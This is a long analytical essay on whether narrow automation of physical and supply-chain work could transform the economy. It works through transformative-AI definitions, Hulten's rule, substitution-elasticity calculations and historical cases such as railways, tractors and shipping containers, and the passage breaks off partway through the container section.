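# Narrow automation of physical and supply-chain work as a route to transformative economic impact

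## The claim and the terms it uses

Narrow automation means replacing human labour on a limited, specified set of tasks with machines that cannot do other work. For example, a warehouse robot drives under a shelf, lifts it, takes it to the worker who picks the orders and goes back for another. A person could carry the shelves too, more slowly, but could also mend the conveyor, deal with an angry driver at the loading dock, or work out what to do with a pallet that arrived without a label. Unlike the robot, a person has general cognition, the ability to understand and carry out almost any mental task that people can do, including unfamiliar ones.

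Some forecasters hold that enough kinds of narrow machines could change an economy as much as the industrial revolution did, without anyone first building a machine that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. Sceptics reply that the work still left to people would hold back everything else.

Both sides reason about tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as carrying a shelf or welding a seam, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The shelf-carrying robot removes the walking from a warehouse job but leaves the manipulation, which means grasping, moving, placing and assembling objects. Factories have long used industrial robots, which are reprogrammable arms with several axes of movement, for some of this manipulation. The shelf-carrying robot needs little understanding because its warehouse is a structured environment, where positions are fixed, the objects are known and nobody wanders through.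 A box that falls into the aisle is an exception, a case the machine cannot handle and a person must resolve. Much of the argument depends on how many exceptions there are and what they cost.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital used to produce it. Economists often write output as Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. Suppose a warehouse pays $400,000 a year to people who walk between shelves, and replaces them with robots that cost $400,000 a year to own, power and repair. Output per worker rises because fewer workers remain, but TFP doesn't change, because handling the same parcels still uses resources of the same value. If the robots cost $100,000 a year instead, the firm frees $300,000 worth of labour and capital for other uses, and TFP rises.

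The other idea is the difference between a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. Take an economy that grows by 2% a year. If automation adds 25% to output over ten years and nothing after that, growth runs at about 4.3% for the decade and then returns to 2%. If automation instead raises growth permanently from 2% to 3%, output is only 10% higher after ten years than it would have been without automation. That gain takes about 23 years to reach 25%, and after fifty years it is 63% and still growing. Over the first decade the level effect raises output more, and a statistician with only ten years of data could easily mistake it for a lasting rise in growth.

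### What counts as transformative

The most influential definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Writing for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, he said that AI would count as transformative if it brought about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser showed how high that bar is in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. He added that business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller.

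Because that definition relies so much on judgment, Karnofsky offered a more detailed one, which AI meets if any one of three conditions holds. First, AI can do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Second, an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives such a transition directly. Third, AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, and/or over 50% of world wages.

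The jobs-and-wages test does not require one machine to do all of this, so a large enough collection of narrow machines could in principle pass. The share of jobs covered would probably differ from the share of wages along the way. Because many people do physical work for low pay, machines for farming, building and haulage might cover most of the world's jobs well before they covered half its wages. The test is also harder than it looks, because a machine that needs help with exceptions is not working unaided, and where a farm hand earns a few dollars a day, the machine has to be about that cheap.

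Karnofsky said explicitly that AI could be transformative without general intelligence, by outperforming people in a small number of domains. But his examples were all cognitive work: reading scientific literature, designing experiments and processing surveillance data. The definition allows for a route through physical work but gives no reason to expect one.

Tests that count tasks have another weakness, because the list of tasks changes as machines take over the old ones. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point this out in a 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and estimate that machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Measured against the tasks of 1800, machines with no cognition passed the test long ago. That is encouraging for the narrow route, but it is also a warning, because people moved on to new tasks and the automated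 ones shrank as a share of the economy.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found a single threshold too coarse and proposed three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and how extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a key sign is a pervasive rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's threshold therefore corresponds to the top level, which electricity does not reach.

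Economists tend to define transformative AI by a number. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define it as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it. They say this might happen through radically new goods or production processes, through a change in which inputs are scarce (cognitive labour above all), or through new kinds of economic organisation. Cheap machine labour for lifting and hauling would fit the first two, although they plainly have cognitive labour in mind.

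The highest threshold is in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which examines whether gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, could grow by more than 30% a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI by growth of about 20–30% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, an increase that would take about one year at Davidson's threshold.

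The same machines can count as transformative under some of these definitions and not others. Suppose narrow systems took over most warehousing, haulage, welding and crop-picking, and TFP ended up 25% higher as a result. Suppose also, as a round figure, that TFP would otherwise have grown by 1% a year. If the gain arrived over ten years, TFP growth would average about 3.3% a year, just over the lower end of the economists' threshold, but only for that decade. If it took twenty years, growth would average only 2.1% a year, below the threshold. The change might meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level if its effects reached well beyond logistics and factories. It would fall short of the industrial revolution and far short of Davidson's 30% a year.

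### Three versions of the claim

So "narrow physical automation could be transformative" is really at least three claims, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

1. A large one-time gain. Machines make goods and transport cheaper, output settles at a higher level, and growth goes back to its old rate.
2. An electricity-scale change. Many different narrow systems spread through farms, building sites, ports, factories and shops until daily life and most industries depend on them, though no single system is general.
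3. A lasting acceleration. The growth rate itself rises and stays up.

The one-time gain is the least controversial, and the dispute is over its size. That size depends on the cost share of the automated tasks, which is the fraction of all spending that goes to them, and on how much cheaper machines make those tasks.

The electricity-scale version of the claim has some historical support. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that no single technology has clearly produced a radical transformation alone, and that clusters of technologies seem to have done so instead. They also think it plausible that many separate AI "services" could reach their highest level of transformation if together they performed most economically relevant tasks. A shelf-carrying robot is not a general-purpose technology, but the batteries, sensors, motors and control software inside it might be, since the same parts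 go into a fruit-picker or a driverless truck.

However, a change on the scale of electricity need not speed up growth. Ramani and Wang note in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* that trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with mechanised farming, steam, electricity and computers. Growth might have faded without these technologies, but someone can still expect robots to matter as much as electricity did without expecting growth to accelerate.

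A lasting acceleration needs a feedback loop, which narrow automation may not provide. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the growth models and found that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. It would also raise the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. With only partial automation, Davidson explains, the standard models run into diminishing returns, because adding machines eventually leaves every worker fully occupied with running the existing ones. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise judges explosive growth plausible with AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and lists physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions. The acceleration claim therefore depends on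 whether a collection of narrow machines could ever complete the feedback loop without people.

### Who holds what

RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) states the optimistic view most directly. RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological disruption, argues that a collection of narrow but capable robots can automate the economy by performing specific valuable tasks. Folding laundry, stocking shelves and picking fruit each require competence only at that task. RethinkX cites chess engines and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that narrow systems can far exceed people. When a robot's software falls short, a human operator can steer the robot remotely while the software learns from the data.

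The point about tasks is sound, and it shows that machines could have a large effect without thinking like people. The evidence is weaker than it looks. AlphaFold and chess engines work on data, so their success is little evidence that a machine can handle a ripe peach. Remote operation puts robots to work sooner, but it saves little labour while each robot needs its own operator. RethinkX also treats the opposing view as a confusion between capability and consciousness, which misses the better objection. A sceptic can agree that consciousness is irrelevant and still ask who will handle the cases the machines can't. RethinkX's own forecast, that by the 2040s there will be virtually nothing a person can do that a machine cannot do better and more cheaply, goes well beyond what "narrow automation" ordinarily means.

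In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a more careful account of how limited systems might add up to broad coverage, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong defines a service here as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Fetching a shelf is an example. Drexler argues that specialised services can be combined to provide complex ones, with some services only coordinating others, so the automation of human tasks can be incremental and still end up thorough. He also separates developing a system from running it, so developers can spend heavily on training once and spread the cost over any number of copies. This helps with robots too, although only their software can be copied for free.

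Drexler's work supports the narrow route less than it first appears to. His collection of services includes one that develops new services, and he presents the whole as a form of general intelligence, though one that need not be housed in a single agent. A fleet of shelf-carriers, welders and harvesters can't design a new machine when a new task comes up. Those machines can stay narrow, but human engineers, or general AI models working alongside them, have to keep extending the range of tasks the machines can do.

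Ramani and Wang argue that the tasks hardest to automate limit AI's economic impact. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where AI makes writing a hundred times faster but construction no faster. The economy might only double in size, because essays are a poor substitute for houses. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and any task that stays slow or costly becomes a weak link that limits total output. Research may work the same way. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report the economist Ben Jones's finding that broad coverage of tasks matters more than superhuman skill at a few.

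This argument both supports and weakens the case for physical automation. Ramani and Wang think it highly unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in manipulating the physical world, since housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all have a sizable physical component. If they are right, an extra machine is worth most in physical tasks. By the same logic, though, automating one physical task just makes the next one the weak link, so the gain stays modest until machines do many of them.

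As of December 2026, general AI models do much of the cognitive work that people do at computers. Automation of physical work lags well behind, and even RethinkX describes today's robots as clunky and at an early stage. The practical question is therefore what specialised physical systems add to an economy where cognitive work is already becoming cheap.

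## How much output rises when a set of tasks becomes cheap

For small improvements economists have a simple rule, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Multiply a task's share of all spending by the percentage fall in its cost, and the answer is the percentage rise in TFP. If packing and shelving take 0.5% of an economy's spending and machines make them 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.05%. The formal version covers many producers at once:

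change in log TFP = sum over all producers of (λᵢ × change in log Aᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP.

Only the direct saving counts, regardless of who supplies whom or where the packers go next, because Hulten assumed an efficient economy. In such an economy, labour and capital are already used where they are worth most, so moving a few workers between equally valuable uses gains almost nothing.

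*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses this rule to estimate how much AI will add to output, multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's inputs give less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade, and that Aghion and Bunel, who disputed some of those inputs, arrived at 0.7 points. Estimates from this rule therefore depend heavily on inputs that are still disputed.

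The rule is reasonably accurate even for fairly large changes. In the middle of Anthropic's three economic scenarios, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it for 40% of the work within those tasks, and the cost of that work falls by 0.45 in logs, or about 36%. Labour receives 60% of all spending, so the rule gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%. Solving the model exactly gives 2.9%.

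Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that the rule is a first approximation that fails for large changes when industries cannot easily replace one another's output. In that case, losses in an industry reduce total output by more than the rule predicts, and gains raise it by less. Allowing for this raised their estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

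Jones and Tonetti prove that when machines improve gradually, switching a task from a worker to a machine doesn't itself raise TFP, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting cheaper or faster at that task, while a person would have improved slowly or not at all.

### Making a set of tasks free

How much would output rise if the machines went on improving without limit? Jones and Tonetti work this out for a standard production function. Call the output of the tasks that machines take over X, and the output of all other tasks Z. Total output Y depends on both:

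Y^r = a·X^r + b·Z^r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The constants a and b measure how important each group of tasks is. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a very large number raised to the power r is close to zero.

1. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its term divided by the total. The tasks to be automated have the share s = a·X^r / Y^r, and the others have 1 − s = b·Z^r / Y^r.
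2. Machines make the first group infinitely productive. X goes to infinity, so X^r goes to zero, which leaves Y_new^r = b·Z^r.
3. Dividing both sides by Y_old^r gives (Y_new / Y_old)^r = b·Z^r / Y_old^r = 1 − s.
4. Raising both sides to the power 1/r gives the answer:

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Infinite productivity on some tasks gives only a finite gain, because the tasks in Z are as slow as before. The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output doubles if the tasks that become free accounted for half of all spending. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is about 0.43, and those tasks must have accounted for 80% of spending to double output. At σ = 0.75 the exponent is 3, and 21% is enough. As σ approaches 1, the gain from even one free task goes to infinity, which is a good reason to doubt that σ is that high.

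No real machine is infinitely productive, but this matters less than one might think. If the automated tasks yield m times as much as before, the same function at σ = 0.5 gives

Y_new / Y_old = 1/((1 − s) + s/m)

Programmers know this expression as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster. If the improved tasks account for one third of spending, doubling their output raises the total by 20%, a tenfold improvement raises it by 43%, and the limit is 50%. Hulten's rule, extrapolated to a tenfold improvement, would give 115%. Under Amdahl's law, most of the available gain comes from making the machines reasonably good, and after that engineers do better to move on to another task.

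In the same expression, the effect of exceptions depends on how long each takes to sort out as well as how many there are. Suppose a person has to step in for one item in twenty. If each exception takes as long as an ordinary item used to take, m is 20 and the gain is 46%, close to the limit. If each takes ten times as long, half the old labour remains, m is 2, and the gain is back to 20%.

### Estimates of σ

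Jones and Tonetti have no direct measurement of σ across tasks, so they infer it from two kinds of evidence.

Many economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues finds about 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should all be higher than σ, because they also capture firms switching a given task from people to machines, which can fully replace people within that task. Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3.

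Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other tasks, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. The share of private business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with σ below 1. The share fell even though firms kept giving computers new tasks, which by itself pushes the share up. As Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

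This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but weak evidence for any particular value. It also comes from computing, and σ might be different for lifting or haulage. Anthropic's economists use 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates are above 1. σ probably also depends on how long firms have to adjust. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies in which the elasticity between a firm's inputs is close to zero over a business cycle. A factory that loses its hauliers tomorrow stops, whereas one that expects expensive haulage for twenty years can move closer to its suppliers, so 0.3 may be too low for a question about decades. I would treat 0.5 as a reasonable middle value and 0.75 as generous.

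### Three sets of tasks

For the first set, warehouse labour, US employers paid about $132 billion in 2025, including benefits, up from $95 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Compensation for Transportation and Warehousing* (2026). The second set is everything American businesses spend on logistics, which came to $2.4 trillion, or 7.8% of GDP, according to FreightWaves' *2026 State of Logistics Report* (2026), a summary of an annual study by the consulting firm Kearney. The logistics figures imply a GDP of roughly $31 trillion, so warehouse labour is about 0.43% of GDP. The third set is Jones and Tonetti's example, tasks that account for one third of GDP.

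The table shows how much output rises if each set becomes free. The figures are arithmetic from the formula, and nobody has forecast them.

| Tasks made free | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warehouse labour | 0.43% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| All US business logistics | 7.8% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 28% |
| One third of GDP | 33.3% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Perfect warehouse robots alone would hardly show up in national statistics. The logistics row shows a larger gain, but robots could not achieve all of it, because logistics spending also covers fuel, vehicles, buildings and the cost of holding stock. Even the full 8.5% gain, spread over ten years, would add only about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, and nothing after that. The gains also depend on the logistics share, which was 8.7% a year earlier, according to AASHTO Journal's *‘State of Logistics’ Report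 Highlights AI’s Freight Impact* (2025). At that share, the three gains would be about 4%, 9.5% and 31%.

No single industry comes close to a transformative effect unless σ is high. The third row shows what a broad collection of machines might do, and that result depends more on σ than on anything else in the calculation.

### Why the second third is worth more than the first

At σ = 0.5, making one third of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by 1.5. Making another third free raises output to 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 times its original level. The second step therefore doubles output, even though its tasks were initially as important as those in the first.

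This happens because once the first third of tasks costs nothing, all spending goes to the other two thirds, so the second set makes up half of spending instead of a third. The pattern is weaker at σ = 0.3, where the first third adds 19% to output and the second adds 35%.

Automating physical work therefore adds more to output once cognitive work is cheap. Suppose AI made a set of cognitive tasks free, and those tasks accounted for one third of GDP and included no logistics spending. Logistics would then rise from 7.8% of spending to 11.7%. At σ = 0.5, making logistics free would add 13% to output instead of 8.5%, and the economy would already be 50% larger. Measured against the original economy, the gain would be about 20%, more than twice the original 8.5%. These figures are calculated from the formula, and they overstate the present gain because cognitive work is nowhere near free and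 some logistics spending pays for planners and dispatchers whose work AI can already do in part.

The argument applies equally in reverse, because cheap physical work raises the value of cognitive automation. It favours robots in 2026 only because cognitive automation is further along.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is in step 2, which holds the output of all the other tasks, Z, constant. This means that everyone whose work the machines take over stops producing. That might be roughly right for the first year or two, but over a longer period most of them would find other work. If they and their equipment were just as productive in the remaining tasks, Z would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), total output would rise by that factor again, and the exponent in the formula would become 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ).

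The difference is big. The gains become 12%, 18% and 38% for all US logistics, and 78%, 125% and 406% for one third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their full model, where labour concentrates on fewer tasks as automation spreads, but they leave it out of their simple formula. The actual gains are presumably between the two versions, since people can't move freely between kinds of work. Anthropic's economists analysed US data for 2010–19 and found that, of the unemployed people from non-cognitive occupations who found a job, only 11% found one in a cognitive occupation.

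The formula also leaves out the extra capital that a richer economy builds. In Anthropic's middle scenario, TFP is 3.1% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher because the capital stock has grown by an extra 14%. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21% under the most restrictive assumption Anthropic's economists tried about how easily the economy can add capital, and by 43% with unlimited capital at the usual return. They lean towards assuming plentiful capital, partly because companies can build computing facilities in a year or two. Automated ports and factories may well take longer, so the gains from physical automation could start out nearer the lower end of this range.

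The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task. For example, people once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. They point out that when every task is essential, adding a new one can reduce output because it can hold up the rest. But cheap machines also make new products possible. If delivery cost almost nothing, households might borrow a ladder for an hour instead of owning one, and the formula leaves out that benefit. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version with new kinds of goods, which they say is much more complicated and produces many of the same predictions.

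Finally, σ may change over time. It rises when builders facing expensive site labour switch to prefabricated walls, or when manufacturers redesign a product to need less assembly. It could fall if the remaining tasks are the ones for which people have found no substitute. Most of these omissions make the gains in the table too small, but even after correcting for them, warehouse robots alone would not produce an industrial revolution.

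### Objections from people who expect faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck costs them most. That seems right, and it favours physical automation, because if office work becomes cheap and haulage doesn't, investors have more reason to pay for driverless trucks. However, the objection is to how fast the model's economy automates new tasks. It doesn't change the gain from automating a given set of tasks, which is the same whether engineers take ten years or fifty to automate them.

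Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, as a third input beside labour and capital that grows with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by allowing for any number of ways to do a task and showing that adding a better one is equivalent to making capital more productive. Their reply doesn't cover how fast the supply of digital workers could grow. For physical tasks, that supply depends on robots as well as software.

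Coey also notes that Jones and Tonetti assume either a person or a machine does each task, but many bottleneck tasks might need both. If a lifting machine lets one electrician do the work of two, output rises on a task that people still perform, and the formula leaves out that gain. Coey admits that proposing such changes to the model is far easier than building one that includes them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires. On this view, robots no longer lack the ability to learn, and their main remaining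 limit is ordinary hardware engineering.

Jones and Tonetti could accept much of this. In their model, too, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. But σ still matters after machines take over the last human task. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the weak links after 2030. If so, the difficulty of replacing energy would limit output, just as the difficulty of replacing electricians does now. However, people can build more power stations much faster than they can raise and train more electricians.

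The forecast also relies on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That trend comes from work on computers, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that it carries over to physical work. More importantly for the narrow route, the objection depends on general-purpose robots. It doesn't apply if machines are only specialised, because electricians and carers would remain weak links.

### Forecasts that leave robots out

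In Anthropic's scenarios, AI transforms cognitive occupations, which make up 62% of employment, but does not directly affect the others, from builders and drivers to cooks and care workers. Anthropic's economists leave out rapid advances in robotics and give this as their main reason for stopping the scenarios at 2030.

The modest scenario adds just 1.6% to GDP by 2030, while the extreme one adds 32%. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would otherwise be and everyone else's are 34% higher, because physical and personal work has become the scarce part of the economy. Those higher wages would give employers a stronger reason to buy robots, but the return to capital also rises, which partly offsets this by making any machine about 16% more expensive to rent. With both changes, a robot that today costs up to 15% more than the worker it would replace would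 become cheaper than that worker.

The model's shares also allow a rough estimate of the gain from automating non-cognitive work. Labour receives 60% of income, and non-cognitive occupations account for 38% of that, or about 23% of GDP. At σ = 0.5, making all their work free would raise output by 29% on its own, or by 56% if cognitive labour were already free. Both figures are too high for narrow machines. The model treats all workers as equally paid, although physical jobs often pay less, and the group includes police officers and care workers, who do not work in structured environments. If specialised machines took over half of this work, the gains would be about 13% and 22%. Spread over ten years, the larger gain would add about two percentage points a year to growth.

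## What tractors, railways, containers and other narrow machines did for growth

Most of the machines behind modern growth were narrow. A locomotive pulls wagons along a track, a combine harvester cuts and threshes grain, and neither can do anything else. Economic historians have argued for sixty years over how much such machines added to output. Their estimates vary widely, largely because they disagree about how the rest of the economy changed once one task became cheap.

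### Railways

Robert Fogel started the debate over how much railways contributed to growth in 1964 with a measure called the social saving. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the freight that American railways carried in 1890 by river, canal and wagon. If a ton of wheat cost $5 to send by rail and would have cost $8 by wagon and barge, the social saving on that ton was $3. Barges were often cheaper per mile than trains, so most of the extra cost came from hauling goods to the water by wagon and from holding large stocks through the winter, when canals froze. Fogel also counted the value of farmland that he assumed farmers would have abandoned without railways because it was too far from water.

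Fogel put the total gain from railways at about 2.7% of national output, according to *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024). His figure suggested that the United States would have reached the same income a year or so later without railways, which many historians had thought indispensable.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced the freight bill with a measure they call market access:

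market access of county o = sum over other counties d of (population of d × τ^(−θ))

Here τ is the cost of shipping goods from o to d, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as shipping gets more expensive. They built a database of the transport network, found the cheapest route between each pair of counties, and estimated how the value of farmland rose with market access. Then they recalculated each county's market access without railways. In that scenario, farmland lost about 60% of its value, which they translate into a loss of 3.2% of national output.

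Fogel treated land more than 40 miles from a waterway as worthless without railways. The market access method instead estimates how much each county gains or loses, including from track laid hundreds of miles away. A new line through Ohio helps a farmer in Iowa sell to New York, but it can hurt a river town that used to face no competition for local customers.

The estimates of 2.7% and 3.2% are close because both methods assume, as Hulten's rule does, that the rest of the economy was efficient. Under that assumption, a factory that grows because of the railway adds nothing to the estimated gain beyond the saving on freight.

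Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped that assumption, and the estimate roughly tripled. They digitised county census returns for manufacturing and found that factories spent, on average, only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. If that ratio also holds for the next unit of production, an extra $100 of inputs yields about $125 of goods. Factories were too small, perhaps because owners charged high markups or could not borrow, so anything that made them grow created a surplus. Counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than others between 1860 and 1880 had 20% higher productivity, which they define as the county's revenue minus its costs. Nearly all of that gain came from the railways making factories bigger rather than better run.

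Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that removing the railways would have lowered US productivity by 5.5% if the population had stayed at its 1890 level. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for the freight itself brings the loss to about 8%. When they let the population shrink, on the argument that many immigrants would not have come to a country without railways, the loss rose to 27%.

The 8% figure is more useful because the immigrants would otherwise have worked in Europe, so a large part of the 27% is a gain for the United States and not for the world. The 8% still assumes that the gap between revenue and recorded costs means factories were too small. If some of that gap covered costs the census missed, such as the owners' own time, the true gain was smaller. Spread over the sixty years from 1830 to 1890, an 8% gain is about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year.

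Railway companies collected very little of the benefit. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the social return on railway capital at 48% a year, of which the companies captured 7%, or about 3.4% a year on their investment. The 48% probably reflects the larger estimate, because it amounts to about $3.8 billion a year in an economy that produced roughly $12 billion. Even a smaller return would show that the saving a firm considers when it buys a machine can be a poor guide to what the machine does for everyone else. The gaps Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured are similar in size to estimates for American manufacturing today, so cheap robot haulage might be worth more than its cost share suggests, provided it leads other firms to expand.

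### Tractors

Before tractors, American farmers had to feed and groom their horses and mules every day, even when there was no work for them. Growing the feed took more than a fifth of harvested cropland around 1915. The tractor made pulling cheap and freed both that land and the hours farmers had spent looking after animals.

Farmers adopted the tractor slowly. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920, 920,000 in 1930, 1.6 million in 1940, 3.4 million in 1950 and 4.7 million in 1960. Adoption was slow partly because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses, which ate the same amount even when they did only half the work. International Harvester's Farmall, with its high clearance and narrow front wheels, solved that problem in 1924. Even then, cotton growers needed a large workforce for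 the harvest, because nobody sold a practical mechanical picker until the 1940s.

Wages were the other reason tractors spread slowly. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed in 2014 that an ordinary model of profit-seeking farmers reproduces this slow spread once it includes actual wages over time and the steady improvement of the machines. The model does not assume that farmers were ignorant or stubborn. Farm labour was cheap in the 1930s, and when wages rose in the 1940s, tractors became worth buying on many more farms.

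The share of American workers in farming fell from about 41% in 1900 to 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026), which takes the figures from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Quartz (2026), using government data, reports that the number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000. Tractors were only part of the cause. Hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields, and city wages drew away workers whom farmers wanted to keep.

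Farming also shrank as a share of output. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture put it at 6.8% of GDP in 1945, 2.3% in 1970 and 0.7% in 2002. As food became cheaper, people wanted only so much more of it, and they spent the savings on other things.

Richard Steckel and William White estimated in 2012 that farm machinery made US GDP in 1954 more than 8% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is more than all of farming contributed to GDP at the time. The gain could be this large because food is essential, and without the machines the country would have had to keep millions more people on the land to produce it. A task's cost share after machines have made it cheap is therefore a poor guide to how much they contributed, because what matters is the share the task would have without them.

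Most of the benefit came from the work that former farmworkers went on to do. Between 1900 and 2000, the share of the workforce outside farming rose from 59% to 98%. This made the non-farm workforce two thirds larger than it would have been with a constant share, equivalent to it growing about 0.5% faster each year. Many of those workers and their descendants did jobs that had not existed before. Quartz reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

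No later machine can repeat this release of workers, because farming now employs only 2% of the workforce, a twentieth of its share in 1900.

### Shipping containers

In the early 1950s, gangs of dockworkers stowed sacks, barrels, crates and loose timber on cargo ships by hand. Marc Levinson's *The Box*, a history of the container, describes the *Warrior*'s 1954 voyage from Brooklyn to Germany with 194,582 separate items on board. Handling the cargo at the two ports accounted for 37% of the total cost of getting the goods to their destinations, and the ocean crossing for under 12%.

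In April 1956 Malcom McLean, a trucking businessman, sent 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Loading loose cargo on a medium-sized ship cost about $5.83 a ton that year. McLean's staff put the cost of loading his boxes at just under 16 cents a ton, a fall of 97%. The gain on whole routes was smaller, but dockworkers still went from moving about 1.7 tons an hour each in 1965 to about 30 on container routes five years later.

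Cranes were an old technology, and those that lifted McLean's containers were no more intelligent than earlier ones. Their task was simpler because the cargo now came in standard boxes. A crane that has to pick up barrels, sacks and pianos needs a gang of people with the judgment to sling each load. When every load is a steel box with the same fittings at its eight corners, the crane needs one attachment, and its operator can ignore what is inside. Structuring an environment usually means arranging the workplace around the machine. McLean's industry also standardized what the machine handled, which removed most exceptions before they reached the dock.

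Workers still had to pack containers by hand, usually at an inland factory or warehouse, so part of the irregular work moved rather than disappeared. Containers were also of little use on their own. Shipping lines spent the 1960s arguing over lengths and corner fittings before they settled on international standards, and ports had to build new quays, cranes and storage yards. Some old ports, including the docks of Manhattan and London, never recovered. Decades later, the standard container allowed ports to run cranes and carriers without drivers.

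The best-known estimate of containers' effect on trade comes from Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller. They compared trade in hundreds of product groups between 1962 and 1990, using differences in when countries opened their first container facilities and in whether products fit into containers. In the 2013 version of their paper, trade between two industrial countries rose by 320% in the first five years after both had adopted containers, and by 790% over twenty years. A free-trade agreement raised it by 45% over twenty years.

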